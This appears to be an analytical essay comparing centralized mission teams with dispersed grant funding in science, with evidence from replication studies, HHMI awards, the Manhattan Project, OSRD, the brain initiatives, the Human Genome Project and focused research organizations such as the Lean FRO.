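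Coordination helps researchers build on each other's results but makes it harder to find out that a result is wrong. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) examined 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene. It checked them against data from a large program that used robots to measure the effects of thousands of drugs on human cells. A claim counted as replicated if the robotic measurements showed an effect in the same direction. About 56 percent of claims replicated, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

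Researchers measured how centralized the research community was for each of 2,493 claims that had support from more than one paper and a consistent effect in the robot data. They used the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, to measure how unevenly papers about a claim were distributed among authors. It is zero if all authors wrote the same number of papers and rises when a few people appear on most of them. The odds of replication for claims from the most centralized communities were 0.36 times those for claims from the least centralized. Among claims with many supporting papers, those from decentralized communities had about a 45 percent higher predicted chance of replicating than those from centralized communities.

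Two papers about the same claim agreed 98.9 percent of the time when they shared an author, compared with 88.9 percent when they did not. When the same people made a claim and first confirmed it, the community studying it also stayed more centralized later. Danchev and colleagues suggest that outsiders then pay less attention to the claim or do not report what they find. A claim widely supported by a single centralized community was only about as likely to replicate as one from a single paper.

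"Centralized" here means that studies have overlapping authors, regardless of how many funders paid for the work or whether anyone directed it. One agency could pay five unconnected laboratories to test a claim, while five small grants could support collaborations that all include the same star scientist. A mission team would probably score as highly centralized, since its members publish together, share methods and read the same literature. It could reduce the risk by spending a small fraction of its budget on having outside groups test its most important results with other methods. Danchev and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off, because repeated collaborations are easier to coordinate and tend to be more productive.

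### Longer funding for selected scientists

The best evidence for concentrated funding comes from HHMI's long, lenient awards to biomedical scientists. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists of similar standing who had won prestigious early-career prizes. The NIH grants had shorter review cycles and more closely defined goals, and were hard to renew after a failure.

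HHMI picks scientists who are already doing well, so Azoulay and colleagues weighted the comparison group to make its earlier careers resemble those of the HHMI investigators. They then compared how each group's output changed over time. They estimate that an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers by 39 percent and the number in the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent. HHMI investigators also published more papers that did worse than any of their earlier ones, which is consistent with taking larger risks. Their subjects also changed in ways that suggest they were exploring new lines of research. The method can't rule out that HHMI's reviewers picked scientists who were about to do their best work anyway.

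These results measure output per scientist, so they are consistent with the studies that found diminishing returns. If an appointment doubled a scientist's budget and raised her number of papers by 39 percent, papers per dollar would fall by about 30 percent, but the number of most-cited papers would rise roughly in proportion to the budget. Large awards could therefore be a reasonable choice for a funder that wants a few exceptional results, but not for one that wants many solid papers. An appointment brings money, security, freedom and prestige together, and the study can't separate their effects. It provides more direct support for longer awards that tolerate failure than for larger awards.

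The comparison between HHMI and NIH scientists does not support central direction, because HHMI's program is a grant portfolio with a small number of large, long awards. The NIH scientists were more closely directed, since they had to propose specific work and show progress on it at renewal. If anything, the comparison suggests that exploratory research does better with less direction. A mission team could still adopt HHMI's long horizon by giving staff several years of secure funding and not punishing them for honest failures.

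Funding of this kind depends on choosing the right people, and much current experimental work is about how to choose them. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) works with more than 30 public funders and foundations in 15 countries. RoRI's *AFIRE Funders’ Forum Event series (2024-2025)* describes a trial in which applicants to Germany's Volkswagen Foundation reviewed one another's proposals. About 74 percent trusted the process to be fair, and 70 percent thought it would find more adventurous proposals than the foundation's usual panel. These are early opinions about a selection method, and the trial doesn't show whether the winners should get large or small grants.

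### Goals that need every part to work

The case against large grants is based on the total number of papers and citations across all funded researchers. If each researcher's output grows more slowly than their grant, that total is highest when the money is spread out. This reasoning is sound for a funder that wants many useful findings, but it can fail when the goal is a single result that has no value until all its parts work together.

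Suppose a funder has $50 million for an instrument with five components that cost $8 million each, plus $10 million to fit them together. One team with the whole budget can just afford to build it. If the funder instead gives a hundred groups $500,000 each, none of them can afford even one component. With the Canadian estimate of b = 0.76 for citations in animal biology, however, the hundred groups would collect three times as many citations as the single team. The portfolio would look more productive on the usual measures, although it could not produce the instrument. This calculation applies the estimate to budgets well beyond the small grants it came from, as does any argument that uses those grants as evidence against a mission team.

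Both sides of the debate recognize that some projects need a minimum scale. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* cites telescopes, particle accelerators, supercomputers and comprehensive databases, which small grants often could not have paid for. Fortin and Currie want to limit the growth of large centers, but they do not deny the impact of the Human Genome Project. The grants they studied all went to individual researchers, so their data could not show what happens when a project passes its minimum scale.

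This argument shows that somebody must pay for all the parts and for integration, but not that one organization has to do everything. The funder in the example could give five groups $8 million each and hire a sixth to put the components together, as a directed program would. It would then face the coordination losses that Cummings and Kiesler found between universities. Those losses are worth accepting if the outside groups are much better at their components than any staff the funder could hire. A single team is more attractive when the parts keep changing and each change affects the other parts.

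Diminishing returns can still apply after a team has enough money to finish. If the instrument needs $50 million, a budget of $80 million may mostly make the work more comfortable, and the extra $30 million might do more good in small grants for a different design. The studies also remain relevant while nobody yet knows what parts the project needs. At that stage a funder is funding ideas, each of which can be useful on its own and which vary enormously in value. Many small grants did well in Canada under these conditions.

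## Large historical programs and their dispersed counterparts

Billion-dollar research programs have been too rare to study statistically, the way Fortin and Currie studied small grants. The evidence is historical, and each program happened only once, under one form of organization. Comparing it with another program from the same period or field gives some idea of how a different form of organization might have done, although the two programs always differ in other ways.

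### The Manhattan Project

The US Army took over American work on an atomic bomb in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used the project's personnel records to show that employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Turnover was so high that contractors hired about 610,000 people by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 had worked on the project by August 1945, when the United States dropped the first bombs. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed them, employed a couple of thousand people at most.

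The spending was just as lopsided. The table gives costs through the end of 1945, from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

| Part of the project | Cost ($ million) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (uranium plants) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium production) | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
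| Overhead and heavy-water plants | 64 | 3% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to two production sites, and most of the workers there were building or running factories. People who call for a new Manhattan Project, as some now do for AI alignment, usually have the Los Alamos laboratory in mind. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, argues that the project was less a scientific effort than a collaboration between the military, the civilian government, industry and universities. An organization of that size would be of little use for a research goal that needs no factories.

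When the project began, physicists had already published the main facts about fission, in which a heavy atom splits and releases energy along with neutrons that can split further atoms. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes the government's official 1945 account, which describes the principles as clear but the calculations as full of untested assumptions. In October 1942 Groves asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need. They said to within a factor of ten, so an estimate of 100 pounds would mean anywhere from 10 to 1,000. Groves had to start planning the plants despite this uncertainty.

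The goal was still easy to specify. The project had to produce a usable bomb powered by a nuclear chain reaction, and a test explosion would show whether it worked. The parts of the project depended heavily on one another. The amount of material the plants had to make depended on the bomb's design, and the design depended on the properties of materials that scientists had so far made only in tiny amounts.

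### From contracts to a single project

Early research on fission was fairly dispersed. Its funding came through contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the civilian agency that organized American wartime research, and from OSRD's predecessor. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports more than 100 of these contracts with nearly 50 contractors, worth $19 million in all. OSRD's leaders disagreed about whether the work had military value, so they asked a committee of physicists who were not closely involved to review it. OSRD handed its research to the Army in May 1943, five months after a group in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction. The dispersed stage accounted for about 1 percent of the project's total spending. The move from dispersed contracts to Army control fits the economic models in which central control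 becomes more valuable as a project nears completion.

Dispersal had already become a problem for the bomb's design, however. In the official history of Los Alamos, excerpted in Los Alamos Science (1983), David Hawkins wrote that even the first nuclear calculations had suffered because the people doing them had no common organization in one place. He thought engineering the weapon would have been impossible without one. Hawkins worked at the laboratory and had some reason to see its creation as necessary, but his account is consistent with how closely the parts depended on one another.

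Although the project was centralized, it pursued several methods at once. In May 1942 its leaders had five ways of producing bomb material under development. Three separated uranium-235, the rare form that can sustain a chain reaction, from ordinary uranium, and two made plutonium in reactors. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior OSRD official, warned that by dropping any of them the government might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". The project gave up two by 1943 and built full-scale plants for the rest. Two of these plants, both for separating uranium, cost about $500 million each, so few funders could afford to pursue several methods at this scale.

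The Manhattan Project was in serious trouble by the spring of 1944. Its uranium plants were far behind schedule. Los Alamos had put most of its effort into a "gun" bomb, which fires one piece of material into another, and had expected the design to work for both uranium and plutonium. But the first plutonium from a reactor had a rate of spontaneous fission five times higher than earlier samples, so a plutonium gun would start its chain reaction too early and fizzle. The project now had no workable design for a plutonium bomb and too little uranium for a gun bomb.

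J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reorganized Los Alamos in two weeks that July. He moved most of its people to implosion, a method that uses explosives to squeeze a plutonium core, and a year later the first implosion bomb worked in a test. No grant program could have redirected so many specialists that quickly. But the move also depended on a small group that had been working on implosion as a backup since 1943. Keeping some people on a backup method is close to what Kitcher's ideal planner would do.

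A method developed outside the project helped with the uranium shortage. Philip Abelson had been working on thermal diffusion, another separation method, for the Navy. The project's leaders had rejected it at the start as less promising. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using it to enrich uranium slightly before feeding it into the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant, and by April 1945 the three methods were working in sequence. Brookings puts the cost of the added plant at under $16 million. Lenfle's main point is that competing methods became steps in one process. It also matters to a funder that an independent group had kept developing a rejected method, while the central project had the authority and money to put it to use within months.

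### Secrecy and open discussion

Groves limited what workers at each site knew about the others, and most employees never learned what they were helping to build. Inside Los Alamos, scientists talked much more freely. In its account of the laboratory's security, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information (OSTI) describes a weekly technical colloquium that helped unify the laboratory. Groves complained that it covered too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that it raised morale. They agreed that scientists could attend but technicians could not.

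The arrangement looks a little like the partially connected groups that did well in the communication experiments. But Groves set it up for security, and it had a clear drawback. He banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at other sites, which Los Alamos needed for its own planning. The secrecy also failed to keep Soviet spies out.

Secrecy also removed most outside checks on the project. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, the head of OSRD, estimated that the bomb would cost $400 million. The final cost was nearly five times as high. Funding grew as the work became harder because the government had hidden the project from almost all of Congress, an arrangement that resembles a soft budget constraint. Because the bomb worked, people rarely count the overrun as a failure. The project began out of fear of a German bomb. Germany never built a serious production program,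 but the work continued and the target shifted to Japan.

Organization was only one reason the Manhattan Project succeeded. It also had wartime priority for labor and materials, access to many of the world's best physicists, and British calculations that had persuaded American officials to take the bomb seriously. A peacetime mission team might copy the project's structure without having any of these advantages.

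### OSRD's many projects

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) is a useful contrast to the Manhattan Project because it worked in the same country during the same war, drew on many of the same scientists, and started the project itself. President Roosevelt created its predecessor, the National Defense Research Committee, in June 1940 and expanded it into OSRD a year later. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) reports that OSRD spent $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts. Its own staff never exceeded about 1,500 people because it decided at the start to pay universities and companies for research instead of doing it itself.

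OSRD was a directed program rather than a grant portfolio. For weapons and equipment, small groups of staff scientists and military officers chose the problems, drew up a plan and looked for a contractor to carry it out. Each contract set a general objective and left the method to the contractor. Contracts usually ran for about six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work went well, so it could drop a weak project without breaking a promise. The medical committee was closer to a grant agency, since it took proposals from laboratories and had panels of medical researchers grade them.

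OSRD worked on dozens of problems, but the top ten universities received 61.5 percent of its research spending, with 23 percent going to MIT and 17 percent to Caltech. The agency expected criticism for this concentration and accepted it because it wanted the best results as quickly as possible. Most of MIT's share paid for the Radiation Laboratory, a mission team inside OSRD's directed program. The laboratory developed radar, grew to nearly 4,000 people, and cost about $100 million, more than Los Alamos.

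Gross and Sampat think such differences arose mainly from how easily OSRD could divide the work. Every part of a radar set affects the others. When someone suggested splitting the Radiation Laboratory's research among several universities, officials decided that this would make it less efficient. The search for malaria drugs consisted of thousands of small, similar tests. OSRD supported tests of more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in humans, and its final survey of the results covered compounds from over 100 companies and institutions. Even this dispersed search had a central office that collected the data and decided what to test next.

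The malaria program found chloroquine too late for use in the war, though it became a very important treatment afterward. The drug that protected soldiers was atabrine, a prewar German compound that American researchers showed to be safe and effective in 1943. Radar, by contrast, went into service throughout the war. The single laboratory may not be the only reason, since radar also started from better-developed science, and Britain had supplied its key component, the cavity magnetron, in 1940.

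In the penicillin program, funding a rival method may have slowed the one that worked, an effect the allocation formula leaves out. OSRD supported an effort to synthesize the drug while companies worked on producing it from mold. Nobody managed a practical synthesis during the war, and the mold method supplied the Allied armies. But some companies reportedly hesitated to build plants for the mold method, because a successful synthesis would have made the plants worthless.

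From these cases, Gross and Sampat suggest that a funder in a crisis should consider how capable the wider pool of researchers is, how divisible the work is, and how easily the funder can screen results. Spreading awards widely makes sense only if all three are favorable. The third condition gets less attention than the others, but it matters a great deal when the quality of research is hard to judge, because funding many groups is of little use if the funder can't tell which have succeeded.

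The effects of OSRD's choices lasted for decades. Its contractors produced nearly 8,000 inventions and 3,000 patents. New high-technology companies grew in number faster over the next 30 years in counties that received more of its money in the 1940s. Gross and Sampat have not yet established how much of this growth came from the wartime contracts and how much from Cold War spending in the same places. Either way, a funder that concentrates its money to move faster may also determine where a field is strong a generation later.

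OSRD's reputation rests partly on histories by its own officials, and Gross and Sampat warn that some of these men had policies to promote. The agency also had an almost unlimited budget and very willing researchers. By October 1941, before the United States entered the war, its work already involved 78 percent of the country's leading physicists. There was no time for basic research, so OSRD mostly applied existing knowledge, and its customer, the military, knew what it needed.

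During the Covid-19 pandemic, Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine program, backed eight vaccines based on four technologies and paid for factories before the trials had finished. By the spring of 2021, three of the vaccines were in use in the United States. Research on treatments, by contrast, was mostly left to individual groups, many of which ran trials of the same drug, hydroxychloroquine, and competed for a limited number of patients. Gross and Sampat argue that an agency like OSRD could have prevented some of this duplication. But vaccines were also a better-defined problem, with decades of research behind them, so organization doesn't explain all of the difference in results.

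### The Human Brain Project and the BRAIN Initiative

In 2013 Europe and the United States each started a large program to understand the brain. The European Union's Human Brain Project began that October with an expected cost of €1 billion. It aimed mainly to simulate the human brain on a computer. The neuroscientist Henry Markram, of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, led the project with two colleagues. In the American BRAIN Initiative, NIH set broad priorities, such as better tools for recording and mapping brain cells, and funded separate groups to pursue them. The initiative had no single model at its center, according to Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014).

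The European project was in trouble within a year. Its leaders' plan for the second round of funding removed a neuroscience subproject and 18 laboratories. In July 2014 critics published the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project*, in which they called the project's approach overly narrow, questioned its governance, and asked for a transparent review. If the review failed, they wanted the Commission to move the money into grants for individual investigators, and they pledged not to apply for the project's partnering grants.

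Frégnac and Laurent explained in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* that the pledge was a serious threat because the partnering projects had to raise about half of the total budget. A mission team with its own staff and a secure budget can survive being unpopular, but the Human Brain Project, though centrally directed, depended on the goodwill of laboratories it did not control.

More than 800 scientists eventually signed the letter, according to Scientific American. Many of them had a stake in the outcome, because they could expect to compete for any grants that replaced the project. But the project itself then organized a mediation, and all but two of the 27 scientists on the committee agreed with the critics on almost every point. Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) reported that the committee objected to the concentration of power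 in a few leading scientists, Markram above all, and told the directors to break the simulation into smaller pieces. It also wanted them to bring back the neuroscience they had cut.

The Human Brain Project's board had already voted in February 2015 to disband the three-person executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* (2015). Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* reported that a 22-member board replaced it. In the same article, Zachary Mainen, one of the critics, said it was unclear whether the new structure would change the science. The mediators had also found money problems. Research Professional News listed reduced EU funding, widening scientific goals and national agencies' reluctance to become partners.

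The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced EBRAINS, an online platform with brain atlases, shared data and simulation tools, which many researchers use, but it did not produce a simulation of a whole human brain. Researchers with BRAIN Initiative funding published an atlas of more than 3,000 types of human brain cell in 2023, and a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, in 2024. Neither program has explained how the human brain works, which was the hope that justified both.

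The two programs had very different budgets, so the comparison is not a clear win for the dispersed one. NIH had asked for $4.5 billion over 12 years, or $375 million a year, while the European plan came to about €100 million a year. The American program's best-known results also came from large, coordinated groups. For example, hundreds of people worked on the fly's wiring diagram, using shared data and software. The BRAIN Initiative could fund teams like this once a method was ready for them, without asking the rest of the field to join in.

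The Human Brain Project committed itself to simulation before neuroscientists agreed on which details of the brain a simulation needed, or on how to tell whether it was right. A simulation needs measurements from many kinds of experiment, so the project's parts depended on one another, which would normally be a reason for central direction. But without an agreed test of success, its leaders couldn't show skeptics that they had divided the work correctly, and the dispute became one about power. The Manhattan Project under Groves also made enormous commitments on very little evidence, but everyone at Los Alamos knew what a successful bomb would do.

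### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project changed how it was organized partway through, so its early and late stages can be compared. NIH and the US Department of Energy launched it in 1990 with a 15-year plan to determine the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA. In the early years the money went to many laboratories, which mapped the chromosomes, improved the technology and practiced on simpler organisms such as yeast and a small worm. Nobody yet knew which sequencing methods would become cheap enough for the whole human genome.

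In 1996, six American centers began pilot projects to test large-scale human sequencing for the Human Genome Project. By 1999 the work consisted of running the same procedure millions of times, and NIH put most of its sequencing money into three centers, at Washington University, Baylor College of Medicine and the Whitehead Institute. Together with a Department of Energy institute and the Sanger Centre in Britain, they formed the core of the project. Twenty centers in six countries contributed to the consortium's 2001 draft, but these five produced more than 80 percent of it.

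The goal of the Human Genome Project was unusually easy to specify, because planners could state how much of the genome they wanted sequenced and how many errors they would accept, at most one in 10,000 letters. The work was also easier to divide than building a bomb or a radar set, since each laboratory could sequence its own stretch of a chromosome without waiting for the others. To fit the pieces together, the participants used common maps and quality standards and agreed to release new data within about a day.

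The project therefore became concentrated for a different reason from the Manhattan Project. Large centers could buy many machines, automate the steps between them and lower the cost of sequencing each letter. Studies of grants for individual researchers often find diminishing returns, but these did not stop the centers from growing, because the centers worked as production lines. Several organizations still shared the work, and each could check the others' methods.

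Competition and better machines may explain as much of the public project's speed as the move to large centers does. Much faster sequencing machines came onto the market in 1998, and that year the scientist Craig Venter started a company, Celera, to sequence the genome with a quicker method and finish before the public project. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the public project completed its sequence in 2003, two years ahead of the original plan. Celera also used the public project's data, so its result doesn't show how a single private team would have done alone.

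Wellerstein suggests the Human Genome Project as a better model than the Manhattan Project for efforts that involve government, universities and companies. It is also a better model because its funders used cheap pilot projects to find out which methods worked before they concentrated the money.

### Choosing from famous cases

All these programs are famous, so they are a biased sample of attempts at hard goals. The way people talk about the Manhattan Project shows this bias. Wellerstein found that calls for "a Manhattan Project for" some cause were rare during the Cold War and became common only after the Soviet Union fell. People call for a new "War on Cancer" much less often, although that was also a large national program with a scientific goal. Wellerstein thinks this is because cancer still kills so many people that the program looks like a failure, perhaps unfairly.

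This bias makes the cases nearly useless for estimating how often mission teams succeed. Three famous successes could have come from four attempts or forty. Including the Human Brain Project helps only a little, because a project that fails in a public quarrel is also easy to remember. The bias is probably worse for dispersed programs, because an unsuccessful set of small grants may never have had a name for historians to look up.

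The Soviet atomic bomb project was a second attempt at the same goal, and it also succeeded under central direction. Wellerstein cites estimates that the project employed about 600,000 people, roughly as many as the American project hired. But Soviet scientists had information from spies and knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, so their success adds much less evidence for central direction than an independent success would.

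Comparisons within a program are less affected by the bias toward studying famous successes. Regardless of the Manhattan Project's fame, its first plan for a plutonium bomb failed and a backup, implosion, replaced it, while a method from the Navy helped enrich the uranium. Some bias remains, because few people would now study how Oppenheimer reorganized his laboratory if implosion had failed too. These episodes show what a director with money and authority can do, but not how often directors use that power well.

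OSRD offers the best chance to compare the two approaches more fairly, without choosing cases by their fame. Gross and Sampat have compiled data on all its contracts from the National Archives, including those that led nowhere. The four programs they describe in detail (radar, fission, penicillin and malaria) are among the best known, and each produced something important. But the agency had more than 20 divisions working on weapons and equipment alone, from explosives to optics, in the same war and under the same leadership. Some relied on one central laboratory and others on many small contracts. Historians could compare them by judging what each division achieved against what it had set out to do.

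## Focused research organizations and the NSF X-Labs

A focused research organization (FRO) is a mission team that a foundation can afford, whereas few funders could pay for a Manhattan Project or a Human Genome Project. Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed FROs in a 2020 policy memo. A year later, Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up FROs and helps govern them. It had launched twelve by April 2026. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) now plans to spend $1.5 billion on similar teams.

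### From bottleneck to handover

An FRO is set up to produce a tool or dataset that a field needs and nobody else is likely to build. According to Marblestone and Gamick's *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (2025), such gaps persist because universities rarely provide the engineering teams to fill them and investors have little reason to pay for tools that anyone may use. Convergent looks for projects that need 10 to 30 full-time staff, $20 million to $50 million, and three to seven years.

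An FRO in the middle of those ranges spends about $7 million a year, roughly nine times the funding level above which Jeremy Berg found that the output of NIH-funded laboratories fell. The case for an FRO therefore depends on the project needing a larger minimum scale than ordinary grants can support.

Finding such projects takes work because scientists seldom plan projects that no funder has offered to pay for. Convergent puts structured questions to researchers, holds workshops and hires fellows to map what a field lacks. Marblestone and Gamick estimate there are perhaps 100 to 200 missing capabilities of the right size. In *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, an interview by the Federation of American Scientists, Marblestone says a project probably isn't an FRO if an existing institution could do it with more money. He also rejects proposals to study a general area or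 form a collaboration, and asks founders what they will build.

The process can be very selective. Convergent ran an open call in Britain with ARIA, the agency behind the Safeguarded AI program, and received nearly 100 applications. Five founding teams spent six months developing their plans, and Convergent Research (2026) announced two new FROs in April. Meridial will work on mapping connections in living brains, and Echo Labs will work on what Convergent calls "ecological intelligence".

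Each FRO has to plan from the start who will look after its result when the money runs out, such as a permanent foundation, a government body or a company. FROs also recruit a committee of outside experts to help them find users, since a tool that works in one laboratory may never be used elsewhere. Some look for partners early. Forest Neurotech, for example, which is developing a brain-computer interface, saved months by using another company's ultrasound chip.

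### What the founders changed

Marblestone and Gamick write that they had a lot to learn about milestones. Many early FRO proposals copied DARPA's practice of writing numerical targets into contracts. Such targets suited the work badly because a team often discovers the right intermediate goal only by failing at an earlier one. Start-up measures such as revenue didn't fit either, since an FRO may have nothing to sell.

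Convergent now advises teams to keep the final goal fixed and revise their near-term goals several times a year. Between the two, teams set intermediate targets that they can adapt and go/no-go points at which they test whether the project's premise still holds. The lowest level of the plan consists of quarterly tasks, which can be as small as "rerun sample set 57".

Flexible milestones make it harder for a funder to stop a project. Missing a fixed target is a clear failure, but a team that revises its target may have learned something or may be in trouble, and an outsider will struggle to tell which. This could bring back the soft budget constraint. Convergent responds by sitting on FRO boards and holding teams to the milestones that matter most. It knows the work better than most donors do, but it has a reputation to protect and would rather not close an FRO. Marblestone and Gamick say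 a go/no-go point might justify abandoning a project early, but they give no example of an FRO that stopped at one.

Money has been a related problem, because a fast-moving team that runs short halfway through has trouble raising more. Convergent therefore tries to secure as much of the budget as it can upfront, which protects the team but further weakens the funder's power to stop it. Marblestone and Gamick also want ways to start a project with just enough money to work on its first difficulties, which would show whether a full FRO is practical.

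Some founders struggled with management, which graduate schools rarely teach. They found it hard to make big decisions quickly or to release something before it felt perfect. Convergent now recommends executive coaches and early hires from industry. Rodriques thinks founders also commonly make the mistake of assuming that secure funding lets them work without listening to anyone else. He tells them to publish early and to keep talking to funders even when they don't need money, because both bring criticism while there is still time to use it.

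The founders initially worried that good scientists would not give up academic freedom and the chance of a permanent post to build infrastructure in a tight-knit team. They report that recruitment has not been an obstacle, although it is hard to compete with technology companies for some senior jobs. People who care about a mission team's goal may indeed need little extra pay to accept direction.

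### The record so far

Convergent Research has raised almost $400 million from more than 30 individuals and institutions, according to its *About us* page. Split evenly among twelve FROs, that would be about $33 million each, before subtracting Convergent's own costs.

The clearest measured gain is in proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. Marblestone and Gamick write that one FRO, the Parallel Squared Technology Institute, has described methods for running nearly 30 times as many samples in parallel. Marblestone told FAS that FROs had improved the "cost-performance" of proteomics 27-fold. These are probably two descriptions of the same advance, but running 30 times as many samples at once cuts the cost per sample 30-fold only if preparation and analysis also become cheaper. Rodriques mentions hundredfold cheaper proteomics as a typical FRO goal. By that standard, the work is well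 advanced but unfinished.

Other FROs have released what Marblestone describes as the largest map of interactions between drugs and their targets, and a global atlas of how efficiently the ocean would absorb carbon if people made it more alkaline. Another has put new brain-interface devices into human studies. E11 Bio is building an imaging system meant to make mapping brain wiring a hundred times cheaper. A few FROs have already become new nonprofits.

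These are real products, but they are only the first half of what an FRO promises. Marblestone and Gamick define success as a "scaled revolution" across a whole field. Their example is DNA sequencing, where the cost of reading a million letters fell from over $5,000 to less than a penny in two decades. No FRO is old enough to judge by that standard. Marblestone and Gamick attribute cheap sequencing to a "fortuitous mixture" of the Human Genome Project, academic discovery and industry, so the example is good evidence that tools matter but much weaker evidence that a single team is the best way to build them.

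Nearly all of this information comes from people who run or fund FROs. Even the FAS interview is between supporters of the model, since Marblestone and Rodriques developed it as FAS fellows. But Rodriques calls the model "still an experiment, or really many experiments", and the founders think most science should happen outside FROs.

A comparison group is hard to find, because Convergent deliberately picks problems that no one else is working on in the same way. But its list of missing capabilities is much longer than its list of FROs. An outside evaluator could track both the gaps that got an FRO and those that didn't, and compare how often the missing tool had been built after ten years. Convergent presumably chooses the most promising gaps, so the comparison would make FROs look somewhat more effective than they are, but it would still be better evidence than a list of achievements.

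A set of FROs is a portfolio of mission teams instead of individual grants. It spreads a donor's risk across neuroscience, ocean chemistry, mathematics and other fields. A funder with a single hard goal gets much less protection, because each FRO is usually the only one working on its bottleneck. A successful ocean project doesn't help a funder who wants a brain map if the brain-mapping team has chosen the wrong method. To get the benefit of multiple attempts, the funder would have to pay for two or more FROs to pursue the same goal with different methods. At $20 million to $50 million each, this is expensive but feasible.

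### The Lean FRO

The best-documented FRO works on Lean, a programming language and *proof assistant* (software that checks every step of a mathematical proof). Leonardo de Moura created it in 2013 while at Microsoft. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Sebastian Ullrich, who began as a visiting master's student, was the only other person adding code to it for several years. Meanwhile, volunteers wrote Mathlib, a library of mathematics in Lean that now has over a million lines. Mathematicians can use results from Mathlib without having to know or trust the people who proved them.

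Lean had outgrown its academic setting by the early 2020s. De Moura and Ullrich earned credit for papers, but their users wanted dependable software. Convergent approached them in 2021, and they founded the Lean FRO in July 2023 with a five-year mission. De Moura told the Simons Foundation that without the funding "it would be impossible to run".

Simons Foundation International gave the FRO $5 million. In 2025 Alex Gerko, the founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $10 million to support two initiatives (Renaissance Philanthropy, *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*). Half went to the FRO and half to a separate Mathlib organization. The FRO's half pays for one principal engineer and four senior engineers to spend three years making Lean easier to use (de Moura, 2026, *The State of Lean*). In July 2026 Amazon announced the largest donation in the FRO's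 history, so presumably more than $5 million. Amazon described it as "substantial, long-term" support (Computer Weekly, *AWS bets big on Lean programming language*).

Companies that profit from Lean have an incentive to let others pay for it. Harmonic, an AI company whose main product relies on Lean, announced a first donation of $300,000 to the Lean FRO in *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*. By contrast, Pramaana Labs, a start-up that uses Lean to verify software, opened in June 2026 with $27 million from investors, more than two and a half times the combined gifts to the FRO from Simons, Gerko and Harmonic.

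Much of what the FRO does would make a poor academic paper. In 2025 it published 12 releases of Lean, replaced the compiler, and cut the memory needed to open all of Mathlib from 6 gigabytes to 3. It also released an automated prover called grind, which Mathlib's contributors have used more than 2,800 times. Outsiders still contribute to the core software. The largest single reduction de Moura reports in the work needed to build Mathlib was 9.7 percent, and one outside volunteer contributed 8.1 points of it.

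Lean therefore combines both structures. A small directed team maintains the language, and a large, loosely organized community uses it to prove whatever it chooses. The community doesn't need much central direction because two strangers' proofs can be used together if both pass Lean's checker and use the same definitions.

Concentrated effort sometimes helps even in the community. Volunteers had been slowly translating a proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out, in a few spare weekend hours. In June 2025 the Simons Foundation brought 57 young researchers to New York for two weeks. In the second week, they worked on the remaining pieces for eight hours a day and finished the translation. The volunteers had already divided the proof into well-defined pieces, and the economic models most favor direction at that stage.

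#### Users and AI mathematics

The number of Lean users has grown quickly. In 2024, more than 30,000 people installed Lean's extension for the code editor VS Code, and de Moura puts the total for 2024 and 2025 at over 90,000. Universities have taught more than 50 courses with Lean.

Some of this growth would have happened without the FRO. Lean FRO's *About* shows that Lean's online forum took 45 months to reach 5,000 members and another 34 to reach 10,000. The FRO existed for only the last 14 of those 34 months. Convergent had also picked a project that was already doing well. In 2021 Lean users had checked a difficult new proof for the mathematician Peter Scholze, and Carnegie Mellon University had received $20 million for a center devoted to Lean. Growth since 2024 also coincides with a surge of interest from AI companies.

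AI companies want Lean because language models produce convincing proofs that may be wrong, and Lean can check them automatically. Developers can also use the results of these checks to train better models. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with Lean, and Harmonic's system reached gold-medal standard a year later. In 2026 the work moved on to research mathematics. By September, Anthropic had announced a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean FRO also lists Lean-verified results on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

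Software engineers use Lean to prove that a program behaves as intended for every possible input, whereas testing covers only some inputs. Amazon has verified parts of Cedar, the language its customers use to write access rules. One of its scientists also used Lean with a language model to check how its Aurora database repairs itself. Microsoft has verified cryptographic code.

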